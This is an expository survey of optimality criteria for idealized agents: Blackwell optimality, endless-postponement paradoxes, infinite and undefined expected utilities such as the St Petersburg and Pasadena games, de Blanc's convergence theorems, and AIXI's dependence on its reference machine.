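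Two policies can also have the same bias. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies each collect a total reward of 2 and end in a state that gives no reward. Their description fits a choice between receiving 2 at once and receiving 1 now and 1 a step later. Both policies have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. With discounting, the first has a value of 2 and the second 1 + γ, so the first is better by 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1 but goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

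Arthur Veinott's family of criteria, from 1969, magnifies such vanishing differences. A policy π* is *n-discount optimal* if, for every rival policy π and every starting state,

lim (γ → 1) [V(π*) − V(π)] / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0.

For n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. For n = 0, it leaves the difference in value unchanged, so a higher total also counts. For n = 1, it divides the difference by 1 − γ. The two ways of receiving 2 then differ by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 1, so the criterion also distinguishes between equal totals when one arrives earlier. Higher values of n distinguish still finer differences in timing, and a policy that is optimal for one value of n is optimal for all lower values.

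A *Blackwell-optimal* policy is optimal at every level. It is usually defined as a policy that is best for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that such a policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions, and that it also maximizes average reward. In the proof, only finitely many stationary policies need to be compared. The difference in discounted value between any two of them is a ratio of polynomials in γ, which can change sign only finitely many times. After the last sign change, the ranking stays the same as γ approaches 1.

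In the two-state example, the threshold for γ is 10/11, or about 0.909. With γ = 0.9, taking the 10 at once is worth 1 and taking the fives is worth about 0.91. With γ = 0.95, the values are −9 and about −8.57, so taking the fives is now better.

No single discount factor, however close to 1, guarantees Blackwell optimality in every problem. In Denis's example, an agent can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε per step, or walk for H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. Walking is better only if γ to the power H exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, a walk of 10 steps requires γ above 0.63, a walk of 100 steps requires 0.955, and a walk of 1,000 steps requires 0.9954. Someone who doesn't know the distance can't tell what discount factor is high enough. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) is one sign that researchers are still working out how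 close to 1 the factor has to be.

A discount factor can also be too high in practice. Dewanto and Gallagher ran a learning method that maximized (1 − γ)V on six small environments, from 1,681 starting points each. It ended up further from the bias-optimal policy with γ = 0.99999 than with γ near the threshold. In the two-state example, the policies' values at γ = 0.99999 are both close to −1 and differ by only about 0.00001, which gives the optimizer almost no signal for choosing between them. Dewanto and Gallagher instead propose maximizing the gain first and then switching to maximizing the bias, without a discount factor.

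### Learning from noisy data

All these criteria assume that the agent knows its environment exactly. To an agent that learns from noisy data, an exact tie in gain looks just like a very small difference. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) illustrates this with two policies. The first earns 2 per step in the long run and has an immediate advantage. The second earns 2 + θ per step, where θ is an unknown number near zero. The second is better if θ is even slightly positive, but if θ is exactly zero, the gains tie and the first is better because of its immediate advantage. An estimate of θ from noisy data will almost never be exactly zero, so when the tie is real, an agent that trusts its estimates will pick the wrong policy roughly half the time, however much data it has.

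Boone and Tuynman's HOPE algorithm treats policies as tied when their estimated difference is small enough. The tolerance after t observations is t^(−1/4), while the error in an estimate typically shrinks like t^(−1/2). After 10,000 observations, the tolerance is 0.1 and the typical error is on the order of 0.01. Because the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the error but still goes to zero, HOPE comes to recognize real ties and eventually detects real differences. Boone and Tuynman prove that its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero for every level of optimality, from gain upwards.

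The agent may never be able to tell that it has succeeded. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after a finite time with a guarantee at a chosen confidence level only if the environment has a unique *Bellman-optimal* policy. Roughly, this is a policy for which no other action in any state would improve the gain, or improve the bias at equal gain. The condition is the same whether the agent wants the best gain, the best bias or Blackwell optimality. Their results also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that early mistakes are reversible. Puterman's two-state example violates this assumption, because an agent can't leave the losing state to try the other action.

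### Losses that grow without limit

An average-optimal policy can lose an unbounded amount of total reward, not just a fixed amount at the start. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) define a policy's *transient value* as the long-run limit of its total reward minus what the best average would have earned over the same time. (If the difference fluctuates, they take the lowest level it keeps returning to.) They prove that an average-optimal policy can have a transient value of minus infinity.

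Most of their paper concerns environments with uncertain dynamics, but the proof doesn't depend on that uncertainty. It uses one state and two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In a simplified version of the construction, an agent takes the useless action on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the good one otherwise. After a million steps it has lost 1,000 in reward, and its average reward is 0.999. After a trillion steps it has lost a million, and its average is 0.999999. The average approaches 1, the best possible, while the total loss grows without bound.

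This requires a policy that changes over time. A stationary policy in this environment takes the useless action with some fixed probability, and any probability above zero lowers the average. Stationary policies in a finite environment always have finite bias, so a designer who considers only those won't meet the problem. But learning agents change over time, and Wang and Si point out that those that never stop exploring usually have a transient value of minus infinity, with losses that typically grow like the square root of time. Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this. It follows a plan suited to the worst plausible environment, keeps testing whether the observations fit that environment, and goes back to ordinary learning for a while when they don't. They also show that no policy can get further and further ahead of the optimal average.

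A finite delay is the simplest way to lose reward without lowering the long-run average, or gain. If the paperclip machine starts work on day k and earns a reward of 1 a day from then on, its gain is 1, whatever k is. Putting off the start by one more day therefore never lowers the gain, but if the machine puts it off every day, its gain is 0.

### The wine and the button

The philosopher John Pollock described an immortal person who owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whenever the owner considers opening it, waiting another day would be better, so the owner never drinks it.

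Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a formal version of endless postponement. An agent has two actions, here called waiting and drinking. Drinking for the first time at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, all other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting. The reward for drinking is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always adds 1/(t(t + 1)) to the available reward, which is tiny by step 1,000 but never zero. Every plan to drink at a definite time is therefore worse than the plan to drink one step later, and never drinking earns no reward, so no policy is optimal.

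The problem is worse when the options are spread over time. An agent that has to name a number once will at least name one, but the owner of the wine faces the choice again every day. An owner who compares drinking now with the best they could still get by waiting will wait every time and end up with 0.

A different problem arises when delay doesn't change the payoff. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step, and gets 1 if it ever presses and 0 if it never does. Every policy that eventually presses the button is optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. But at every step, pressing and waiting tie, because an agent that waits can still press later and get 1. If the agent breaks ties in favour of waiting, it will never press and will get 0, the worst possible payoff, even though each choice to wait was optimal when the agent made it.

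An agent can avoid postponing the button press forever by picking a whole policy at the start and sticking to it. It can also toss a fair coin at every tie, because the chance that it never presses is then ½ × ½ × ½ × …, which is zero. Neither method works for the wine, because there is no best policy to pick at the start, and waiting is strictly better at every step, so there are no ties for a coin to break.

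One remedy in the wine example is to accept a result close to the best possible. By waiting beyond day t, the owner can gain at most 1/t, so an owner who drinks as soon as this falls to 0.01 will drink on day 100 and get 0.99. The rule must not let the owner keep replacing one good plan with another. On day 50, a plan to drink on day 200 is within 0.01 of the best possible, and on day 200, so is a plan to drink on day 1,000. An owner who keeps switching to later plans in this way never drinks.

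### Relying on one's later self

The procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in work on self-modifying AI, also involves a button that someone has to press at some point. The agent concludes that its later self will make sure someone presses the button, since that later self has the same goal and reasons equally well. It therefore leaves the button alone. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. The agent that breaks ties by waiting believes only that it can still get 1, which is true at every step, whereas the agent in the paradox believes at every step that the button will be pressed, which is false.

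Accurate self-knowledge does not solve the problem, even though an agent that knew it would go on waiting would see that waiting is worth 0, and would press. Suppose the agent always predicts itself correctly and presses exactly when it would not press at any later step. If it presses at some step, it must never press again. But then at the next step it has no later press to rely on, so the rule requires it to press there, which is a contradiction. If it never presses, the rule requires it to press at once. No pattern of behaviour fits the rule, so a real agent must either predict itself wrongly or sometimes press when it could have left the job for later. Stephen Yablo's paradox has the same structure: in an endless line of people, each says that everyone further along is speaking falsely.

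### Doubt and discounting

Both problems assume that the opportunity lasts forever. Discounting effectively removes that assumption. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that a discount factor γ gives the same values as a 1 − γ chance of everything ending at each step. For any γ below 1, pressing the button now is worth more than pressing it later. The advantage over waiting k steps is 1 − γᵏ, which vanishes as γ approaches 1, but the n = 1 criterion still distinguishes the two choices, just as it distinguishes receiving 2 at once from receiving it in two parts. Pressing at once is therefore Blackwell optimal.

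The wine problem has no Blackwell-optimal policy. With a discount factor γ, waiting one more step after step t multiplies the value of drinking by γt²/(t² − 1), which is above 1 as long as t is less than 1/√(1 − γ). The best time to drink is around step 10 for γ = 0.99, step 100 for γ = 0.9999 and step 1,000 for γ = 0.999999. This time increases without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy remains best for every γ close enough to 1. The theorem that guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy doesn't apply because the problem has infinitely many states, one for each age of the wine.

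Even a slight suspicion that the opportunity might end before the next step makes pressing the button now strictly better than waiting. With the wine, such a suspicion may not be enough to make the owner drink. Suppose the owner is 99.9% sure that the bottle is safe, and otherwise thinks that it has a 1% risk of breaking every day. A long enough wait then has an expected value of nearly 0.999, which is more than the owner would get by drinking on any day before the thousandth. By the thousandth day, the bottle's survival has cut the owner's doubt to a few chances in a hundred million, while drinking still gives up 0.001 compared with waiting forever for perfection. The owner keeps waiting because the doubt shrinks faster than the remaining gain from waiting.

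### Continuity

Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*. Their setting generalizes AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, by letting utility depend on the whole history of actions and percepts instead of a sum of rewards. Continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough from the start must have close utilities. More exactly, the first n steps of any endless history can continue in many ways, and the highest and lowest utilities among those continuations (or the limits that the utilities come arbitrarily close to) must converge on the utility of the actual history as n grows.

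The wine and button examples both fail this test because of the history in which the agent waits forever, which has utility 0. After n steps of waiting, the agent could still wait forever and get 0, or act later and get 1 or nearly 1. The gap between the lowest and highest possible utilities therefore remains 1 however large n is.

The proof that continuity guarantees an optimal policy starts with a series of policies whose expected utilities approach the best conceivable value. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, so infinitely many policies in the series must agree on the first action. Infinitely many of those must also agree on how to respond to every possible first percept, and so on. Repeating this for every step defines a limit policy, which matches some policy in the series for any given number of initial steps. If utility is continuous, the limit policy's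 expected utility equals the best conceivable value, so the limit policy is optimal. Without continuity, this last step can fail. In the wine example, the series is "drink at step 2", "drink at step 3" and so on. The utilities of these policies approach 1, but their limit is "never drink", which has utility 0.

A continuous utility function also protects an agent that chooses one step at a time and breaks ties badly. Each choice the agent makes keeps the best possible value within reach. In a deterministic world, continuity makes the value still within reach converge to the value the agent actually gets, so the agent gets the best possible value. Continuity rules out the button case, where the value within reach stays at 1 forever but the agent gets 0. When chance is involved, the same result holds in expectation, provided that utility is also bounded.

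Continuity of the utility function is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. The button problem has optimal policies without it, and so does the goal of never breaking a certain vase. The history in which the vase survives forever has utility 1, but after any number of steps the agent could still break it and get 0, so the utility function is discontinuous. Endless postponement requires utility to drop at the limit, whereas here the limit of ever longer periods of care is the best history, and an agent that is careful at every step achieves its goal.

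Discounted reward is continuous if rewards are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps adds at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 0.0003. Any other weights with a finite sum also make the objective continuous. Average reward, with rewards in the same range, is discontinuous at every history, because any finite beginning can continue in a way that gives an average of 0 or in a way that gives an average of 1. An average-optimal policy exists in a finite MDP because there are finitely many states, not because of the objective.

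The guarantee doesn't cover someone who wants something to happen eventually and doesn't care when. If utility is continuous, the value of pressing the button at step t must approach the value of never pressing it as t grows. So either a press in the distant future is worth almost nothing, or never pressing is nearly as good as pressing. Someone who thinks that curing a disease in a million years would be just as good as curing it today, and far better than never curing it, has a discontinuous utility function, and no choice of weights will express that view exactly. A designer can make the value fade as late as they like, but the continuity condition doesn't determine how late.

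## Undefined and infinite expectations

An expected utility can be infinite or fail to exist even when every outcome has a finite utility. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum that defines the expected utility may grow without limit or depend on the order of its terms. An agent can therefore be unable to rank its actions even if it doesn't believe in an infinite universe or an endless future, and even if its utility function assigns no infinite values.

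### The St Petersburg game

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter in 1713. In the modern version of his game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes it, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

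Half the time the player gets only 2, and the chance of getting more than 1,000 is about 1 in 500. If the organiser calls the game off after ten tosses, its expected utility is 10, and if after a hundred, it is 100. Without a limit, the expected utility is infinite, although the player is certain to win a finite amount.

Bernoulli's game paid money, and Gabriel Cramér answered in 1728 that money matters less the more of it one has. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, Cramér's version of the game is worth about as much as 2.9 coins for certain. Karl Menger later showed that bigger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. For a player with square-root utility, paying 4ⁿ coins on toss n is enough, because the square root of 4ⁿ is 2ⁿ. Large enough prizes have the same effect for any utility function without an upper bound, which is why modern authors state the prizes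 in units of utility.

A player would rather have a St Petersburg ticket than any prize it could pay, so whatever the coin shows, the winner would trade the prize for a fresh ticket. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that no outcome could be worth exactly as much as the ticket. Every finite prize is worth less, and anything worth more than every finite prize would also be worth more than the ticket, since the ticket is sure to pay a finite amount. They also show that these preferences violate an infinite version of the independence axiom, on which improving every prize in a gamble should improve the gamble. If the organiser replaces each prize with a fresh ticket, the player prefers the new prize in every case, but the new gamble always yields one St Petersburg ticket, so it is no better than the original.

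Sums like this also arise outside games. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that someone can be certain that the future is finite and still assign it an infinite expected duration. Suppose the risk that everything ends is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is, and all values between 0 and 1% are equally likely. Risks between 0.1% and 1% have a probability of 90% and contribute about 230 years to the expected duration. Risks between 0.01% and 0.1% are a tenth as likely, but the future lasts ten times as long under them, so they also contribute about 230 years. Each further tenfold step down adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many steps, so the expected duration is infinite.

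Standard arithmetic also gives the value ∞ to a St Petersburg game with one unit added to every prize, to a game with every prize doubled, and to a mere half chance of playing. An agent that goes by expected utility is therefore indifferent between holding a ticket and tossing a coin for one. (Several proposed orderings do tell these gambles apart.)

### The Pasadena game

In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a game that has no expected utility, not even an infinite one. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd, the player gains 2ⁿ/n units of utility, and if n is even, the player loses that amount.

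| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | +2 | −2 | +8/3 | −4 | +32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | +1 | −1/2 | +1/3 | −1/4 | +1/5 |

Added from left to right, the bottom row approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

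1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it gives

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each term here is half the corresponding term of the original sum, so changing only the order has reduced the total from ln 2 to half of ln 2, about 0.35.

Adding the terms in a different order can give a different total. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, although the individual terms shrink towards zero. To reach 1.5, for example, one adds positive terms until the running total passes 1.5 (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 is about 1.53), then one negative term, which takes it down to about 1.03, then positive terms until it passes 1.5 again, and so on. The overshoots shrink as the terms do, so the total approaches 1.5. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms of such a series can be ordered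 so that the total approaches any number, or plus or minus infinity.

The standard definition of an expectation avoids this arbitrariness by adding up gains and losses separately and then subtracting. When both totals are infinite, the expectation is undefined. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) illustrates this with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The St Petersburg game has an infinite total gain and no losses, so its expectation is ∞. The Pasadena game's expectation is undefined because the subtraction would be ∞ − ∞.

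Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the tosses as the natural order for the sum. In their story, the organiser writes each possible payoff on a card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is the same, so the order of the cards can't affect its value. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, and that its trouble with the game is that it gives several conflicting verdicts, not that it gives none. Conflicting verdicts are little help to someone deciding whether to play, unless something about the game itself picks out one order.

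The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it is clearly better, but comparing expectations can't show this because neither game has one. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen report Terrence Fine's result that a standard set of axioms allows an agent to prefer the Pasadena game. Hájek and Nover suggest in *Perplexing expectations* that further axioms might settle what the Pasadena game is worth.

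Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the Pasadena game at ln 2 for a reason that doesn't depend on the order of the tosses. If someone plays the game a large, fixed number of times, the average payoff is very likely to be close to ln 2. The corresponding figure for the Altadena game is 1 + ln 2, so Easwaran's rule correctly ranks that game higher. If play continues forever, however, the average will almost certainly reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values instead of converging. Sprenger and Heesen object that Easwaran's rule ignores outcomes with a tiny probability, and that ignoring such outcomes can support any verdict. Ignoring a tiny probability of the worst averages leaves a gamble with limited losses and an infinite expectation, while ignoring a tiny probability of the best ones makes the expectation minus infinity. This objection is serious because the game's very unlikely outcomes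 are what make it peculiar.

### A small chance is enough

The expected utility of the St Petersburg game depends on what the agent believes about the bank, so it can be infinite even if, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected, no bank could pay the larger prizes. Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* describes an imaginary person who gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to the offer being genuine. A trillionth of infinity is still infinity, so the offer has infinite expected utility for this person.

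Undefined values spread in the same way. If making 100 paperclips has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a Pasadena game, then the expected utility of making them is undefined, because it is the sum of a finite number and a trillionth of an undefined value.

A more careful sceptic might trust the bank to pay small prizes but trust it less as the prizes grow. Let t(n) be the probability the agent gives to the bank paying if the first heads comes on toss n. Each term of the St Petersburg sum was 1, so with imperfect trust it becomes t(n), and the expected utility is t(1) + t(2) + t(3) + …. If t(n) is 1/n², the total is about 1.64. If t(n) is 1/n, the total is infinite, even though the agent then gives the bank only a 1% chance of paying on toss 100. For the sum to be finite, t(n) has to approach zero as n grows, which means the agent gives no probability to the bank honouring the whole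 contract.

Hájek finds this hard to accept. It makes the agent certain of something that logic doesn't guarantee, which violates *regularity*, the principle that only contradictions should get probability zero. It also makes a person's beliefs depend on the stakes, since a probability distribution that is reasonable when the prizes grow slowly would become unreasonable when they grow fast, even though the coin and the bank are the same.

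Hájek and Smithson, in *Rationality and Indeterminate Probabilities*, describe this as a conflict between staying open-minded and being able to act. They propose giving the Pasadena game an indeterminate probability that ranges from zero to some positive number. The agent stays open-minded because the range includes positive values, and it can still choose because the range includes zero. But every positive value leaves the expectation undefined, so only the zero guides the choice, and in practice the agent acts as if it had ruled the game out.

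### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should believe. He reasoned that salvation has infinite utility and every other outcome has finite utility, so believing has infinite expected utility, however small the probability, while not believing has finite expected utility. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants these premises and shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a person tosses a coin and believes in God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinity. Believing only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, also has the same expected utility as simply believing.

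An act can have infinite expected utility without deliberate randomizing. Someone who ignores Pascal's wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, as does someone who practises devil worship. If every act leaves a chance above zero, every act has infinite expected utility, and comparing expected utilities gives no reason to choose one over another. Since practical reasoning plainly isn't useless, Hájek concludes that decision theory should not use infinite utilities in this way.

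In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton (2011) replies that a person who rolls the die and doesn't get a six is back where they started. If rolling was rational the first time, it is rational again. Repeated rolls will eventually produce a six, so the person might as well believe straight away. Hájek had claimed that even after a failed roll, the person's expected utility is infinite whatever they do next. Monton compares this to claiming that a losing lottery ticket keeps its value after the draw.

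Monton is right about the ticket, but he concedes at the end of his paper that the person who holds it may still come to believe some other way. If belief isn't simply a matter of choice, an ordinary atheist's life has some chance of ending in belief, and its expected utility is arguably infinite. He also concedes that deciding to wait fifty years before believing has infinite expected utility, as long as one might live that long. When the fifty years are up, the person can make the same calculation again, so Pascal's argument allows the same kind of endless postponement that keeps the owner of the improving wine from drinking it.

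The atheist in this example can affect the chance of winning the infinite prize, since believing outright gives a better chance of salvation than tossing a coin. The two options tie only because p × ∞ is the same for every positive p. Hájek discusses George Schlesinger's proposal to break such ties by choosing the option that makes the prize most probable. This would favour belief, although Pascal's own argument contains no such rule. Schlesinger's rule wouldn't help a paperclip machine that suspects there are infinitely many paperclips elsewhere, because nothing the machine does changes the probability of that.

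If a machine suspects, even slightly, that each of its options could produce infinite value, all of them tie with an expected utility of ∞. Schwitzgebel notes in *How Not to Calculate Utilities in an Infinite Universe* (2023) that even a 0.01% chance that an act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones makes its expected utility undefined.

### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc proved that some very open-minded agents can't avoid these problems by ignoring a few strange gambles and religious hypotheses. In the first theorem of his *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the environment is a function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. It assigns a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far,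 where a function is computable if some program can calculate its output for every input.

De Blanc also requires that the probabilities not be too small. If all possible programs are numbered, there must be a computable rule that takes a program's number and returns a positive lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis that the program expresses. For instance, a prior that gives the i-th program a weight of 2⁻ⁱ satisfies this requirement. The prior itself need not be computable.

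The second theorem, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), concerns an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, as AIXI does, and whose utility depends on its entire infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc calls a utility function *computably unbounded from above* if a program can read the beginning of a percept sequence and return a number that the utility is sure to reach, whatever comes next. The program may never return an answer for some beginnings, but the answers it does return must be correct, and there must be no limit to how high they go. For example, suppose the paperclip machine receives a report of its final output, one digit at a time with a stop sign at the end, and its utility is the reported number, or 0 if the stop sign never comes. Once the stop sign arrives, a program can read off the utility, which can be arbitrarily large.

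The proof relies on short programs being able to output enormous numbers. A few lines of code can specify 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and a few more can specify a far larger number. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs on the list outputs, ignoring programs that never finish. For every computable function f, B(j) is greater than f(j) for infinitely many j. Otherwise, f(j) plus some constant c would exceed B(j) for every j. But some program finds its own number m on the list and outputs f(m) + c, so B(m) is at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.

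De Blanc turns the program that outputs B(j) into a hypothesis that the environment reproduces everything the agent has observed so far and then delivers percepts worth at least B(j). The conversion is mechanical, so a program can calculate a positive lower bound on the hypothesis's probability. One divided by that bound is therefore also computable, and B(j) exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, the hypothesis's probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge.

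The 2007 paper concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The 2009 paper distinguishes the ways in which convergence fails:

- If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined.
- If it is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is either −∞ or undefined.
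- If it is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because the hypotheses in the proof fit everything the agent has observed, so updating can't make them less probable than they were at the start.

These hypothetical environments also deliver the same percepts whatever the agent does, so the expected utility of every policy fails to converge because of possibilities the agent cannot influence. Ignoring those possibilities and comparing policies on the rest does not solve the problem. The agent's hypotheses also include environments that deliver the same huge utilities only if the agent takes one particular action, and others that do so only if it takes a different one. By the same construction, these environments make the difference in expected utility between two policies fail to converge as well.

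### Does an agent need such a prior?

De Blanc doubts his theorem's assumption that utility depends only on percepts. He compares an agent with such a utility function to a person who cares about their perceptions of their family and not about the family. His theorem doesn't cover the machine that counts actual paperclips, although he thinks the argument may extend to some objectives of this kind.

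The assumption that utility is *computably* unbounded also matters. De Blanc mentions an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of its percepts, meaning the length of the shortest program that generates them. This complexity has no upper bound, but no program can certify high values of it. With weights of 2⁻ⁱ, the expected utility of a computable policy is finite, because the percepts resulting from the i-th program have a complexity of only about log i, plus a constant. However, an objective that no program can evaluate is of little use to a designer.

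The assumptions about the prior are harder to assess. Giving every computable hypothesis some probability, as AIXI does, is attractive because an agent can never learn that a hypothesis is true once it has ruled it out. But an agent can act sensibly with a narrower range of hypotheses, and people don't consider every program. De Blanc's theorem is about idealized agents that don't rule out any computable hypothesis.

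Any agent that assigns a positive weight to every program by a computable rule automatically satisfies the lower bound on the prior. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis can violate the bound only if its probabilities shrink so fast that no program could calculate a positive lower bound for them.

Narrowing the range of hypotheses makes convergence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the agent considers only programs that finish within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the program in bits, and gives each a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. A program of length n can still output a number with about 2ⁿ digits, so the utilities grow far faster than the weights shrink. To fix this, the agent would have to choose its weights to suit its utilities, making its beliefs depend on the stakes, which Hájek found odd in the St Petersburg game.

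A bounded utility function makes every expectation finite without any change to the prior, and de Blanc suggests that this may be the simplest solution. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. These conditions also imply that utility is bounded. If it weren't, there would be histories whose utilities grow without limit while they agree with a single endless history for longer and longer, so utility would not be continuous at that endless history. Their result is consistent with de Blanc's theorems, which don't apply to agents with bounded utility.

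### Equal value and no value

De Blanc's results imply that if the paperclip machine's utility is the number in its report, which is never negative, every policy has an expected utility of +∞, so all policies tie. If the report can also show a deficit of any size, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Neither machine has a reason to prefer one policy to another, but they can behave differently.

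Most computers use a standard arithmetic in which infinity equals infinity, while ∞ − ∞ is undefined and produces a special value called "not a number". Testing whether this value is greater or less than anything else always returns false. Suppose a program searches a list for the best option. It starts with a score of −∞ and no option selected, and switches whenever an option has a higher score than the current one. If every score is +∞, it selects the first option and keeps it. If every score is undefined, it selects nothing. Adding an option with a score of 3 makes no difference in the infinite case, because 3 is less than ∞. In the undefined case, the program selects the new option, because only that option's score tests as higher than −∞.

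The theory itself gives no reason to favour the option worth 3 over options of undefined value. *Exceeding Expectations* holds that expected utility reasoning permits choosing either the Pasadena game or a certain payoff of 100. The same would be true if the certain payoff were 101. An agent could therefore exchange 101 for the Pasadena game and then, before anyone tosses the coin, exchange the game for 100. Both exchanges are permissible, but together they leave the agent with one unit less. This can't happen when the options are tied, because if one option is exactly as good as a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, then the first is exactly as good as the third. No series of exchanges between tied options can therefore leave the agent worse off by its own measure.

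## Prior beliefs that make actions irrelevant

Bounded utility makes every expected utility finite, but all policies can still have the same expected utility. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that has finitely many actions, earns rewards between 0 and 1 and lives for a fixed number of steps, yet ranks all its policies as exactly equal solely because of its prior.

### AIXI and its reference machine

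The agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized maximizer of expected reward over all computable environments. Its prior favours simple environments by giving each one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments.

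A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, as the reference machine. Any such machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translation program, or compiler. Switching machines therefore changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the size of the compiler.

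The choice of machine has a limited effect on pure prediction. The number of errors that an ideal predictor makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, even if the sequence is endless. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a similar result for trained predictors that approximate the ideal. However, the survey *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that this falls well short of showing that two machines lead to the same predictions, and that many people see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

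A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so evidence keeps correcting it. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that it has no comparable protection against a bad choice of universal Turing machine.

### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for m steps. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. The machine passes the agent's action to the environment unchanged if the bit for that step is 0, and swaps it for the other action if the bit is 1. All strings of m bits are equally long and so get equal weight. The agent therefore believes that at every step a fair, hidden coin toss decides whether the environment receives its action or the opposite one.

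Imagine a step at which the environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it receives action 1, and with probability 0.2 if it receives action 0. The expected rewards are

- for choosing 1: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55;
- for choosing 0: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.55.

Experience doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer either action. If it chooses 1 and gets the reward, it can infer that the environment probably received a 1 (the probability is 0.9/1.1, or about 82%), and that the hidden bit was therefore probably 0. But the next step has its own hidden bit, about which the agent has learned nothing. Suppose it has tried each action fifty times, and action 1 has always earned a reward and action 0 never has. A person would conclude that action 1 is the better choice, but the agent still gives the next hidden bit even odds. It may conclude that the first hundred bits were all 0, but its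 prior gives a string of zeros no more weight than any other string.

The same reasoning applies to whole policies. Whatever sequence of m actions the agent chooses, m fair coin tosses turn it into each of the 2ᵐ possible sequences with equal probability. The agent therefore expects the same percepts from every policy, so every policy is optimal and only a tie-breaking rule determines what the agent does. With more than two actions, the machine numbers the actions and shifts each choice by a uniformly random amount, wrapping around at the end of the list, before passing it to the environment.

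This agent thinks its actions may matter a great deal, but it has no idea which action is better and no hope of finding out. This is true only if the two possibilities balance exactly. If each hidden bit in the example had a 51% chance of being 0, action 1 would be worth 0.557 and action 0 only 0.543.

Giving a small weight to an ordinary prior also restores the agent's ranking of policies, just as a little doubt does for a paperclip machine that is 99.9% sure its press is disconnected. If a designer gives the indifference prior a weight of 99.9% and the ordinary prior 0.1%, the agent picks the policy that is best under the ordinary prior.

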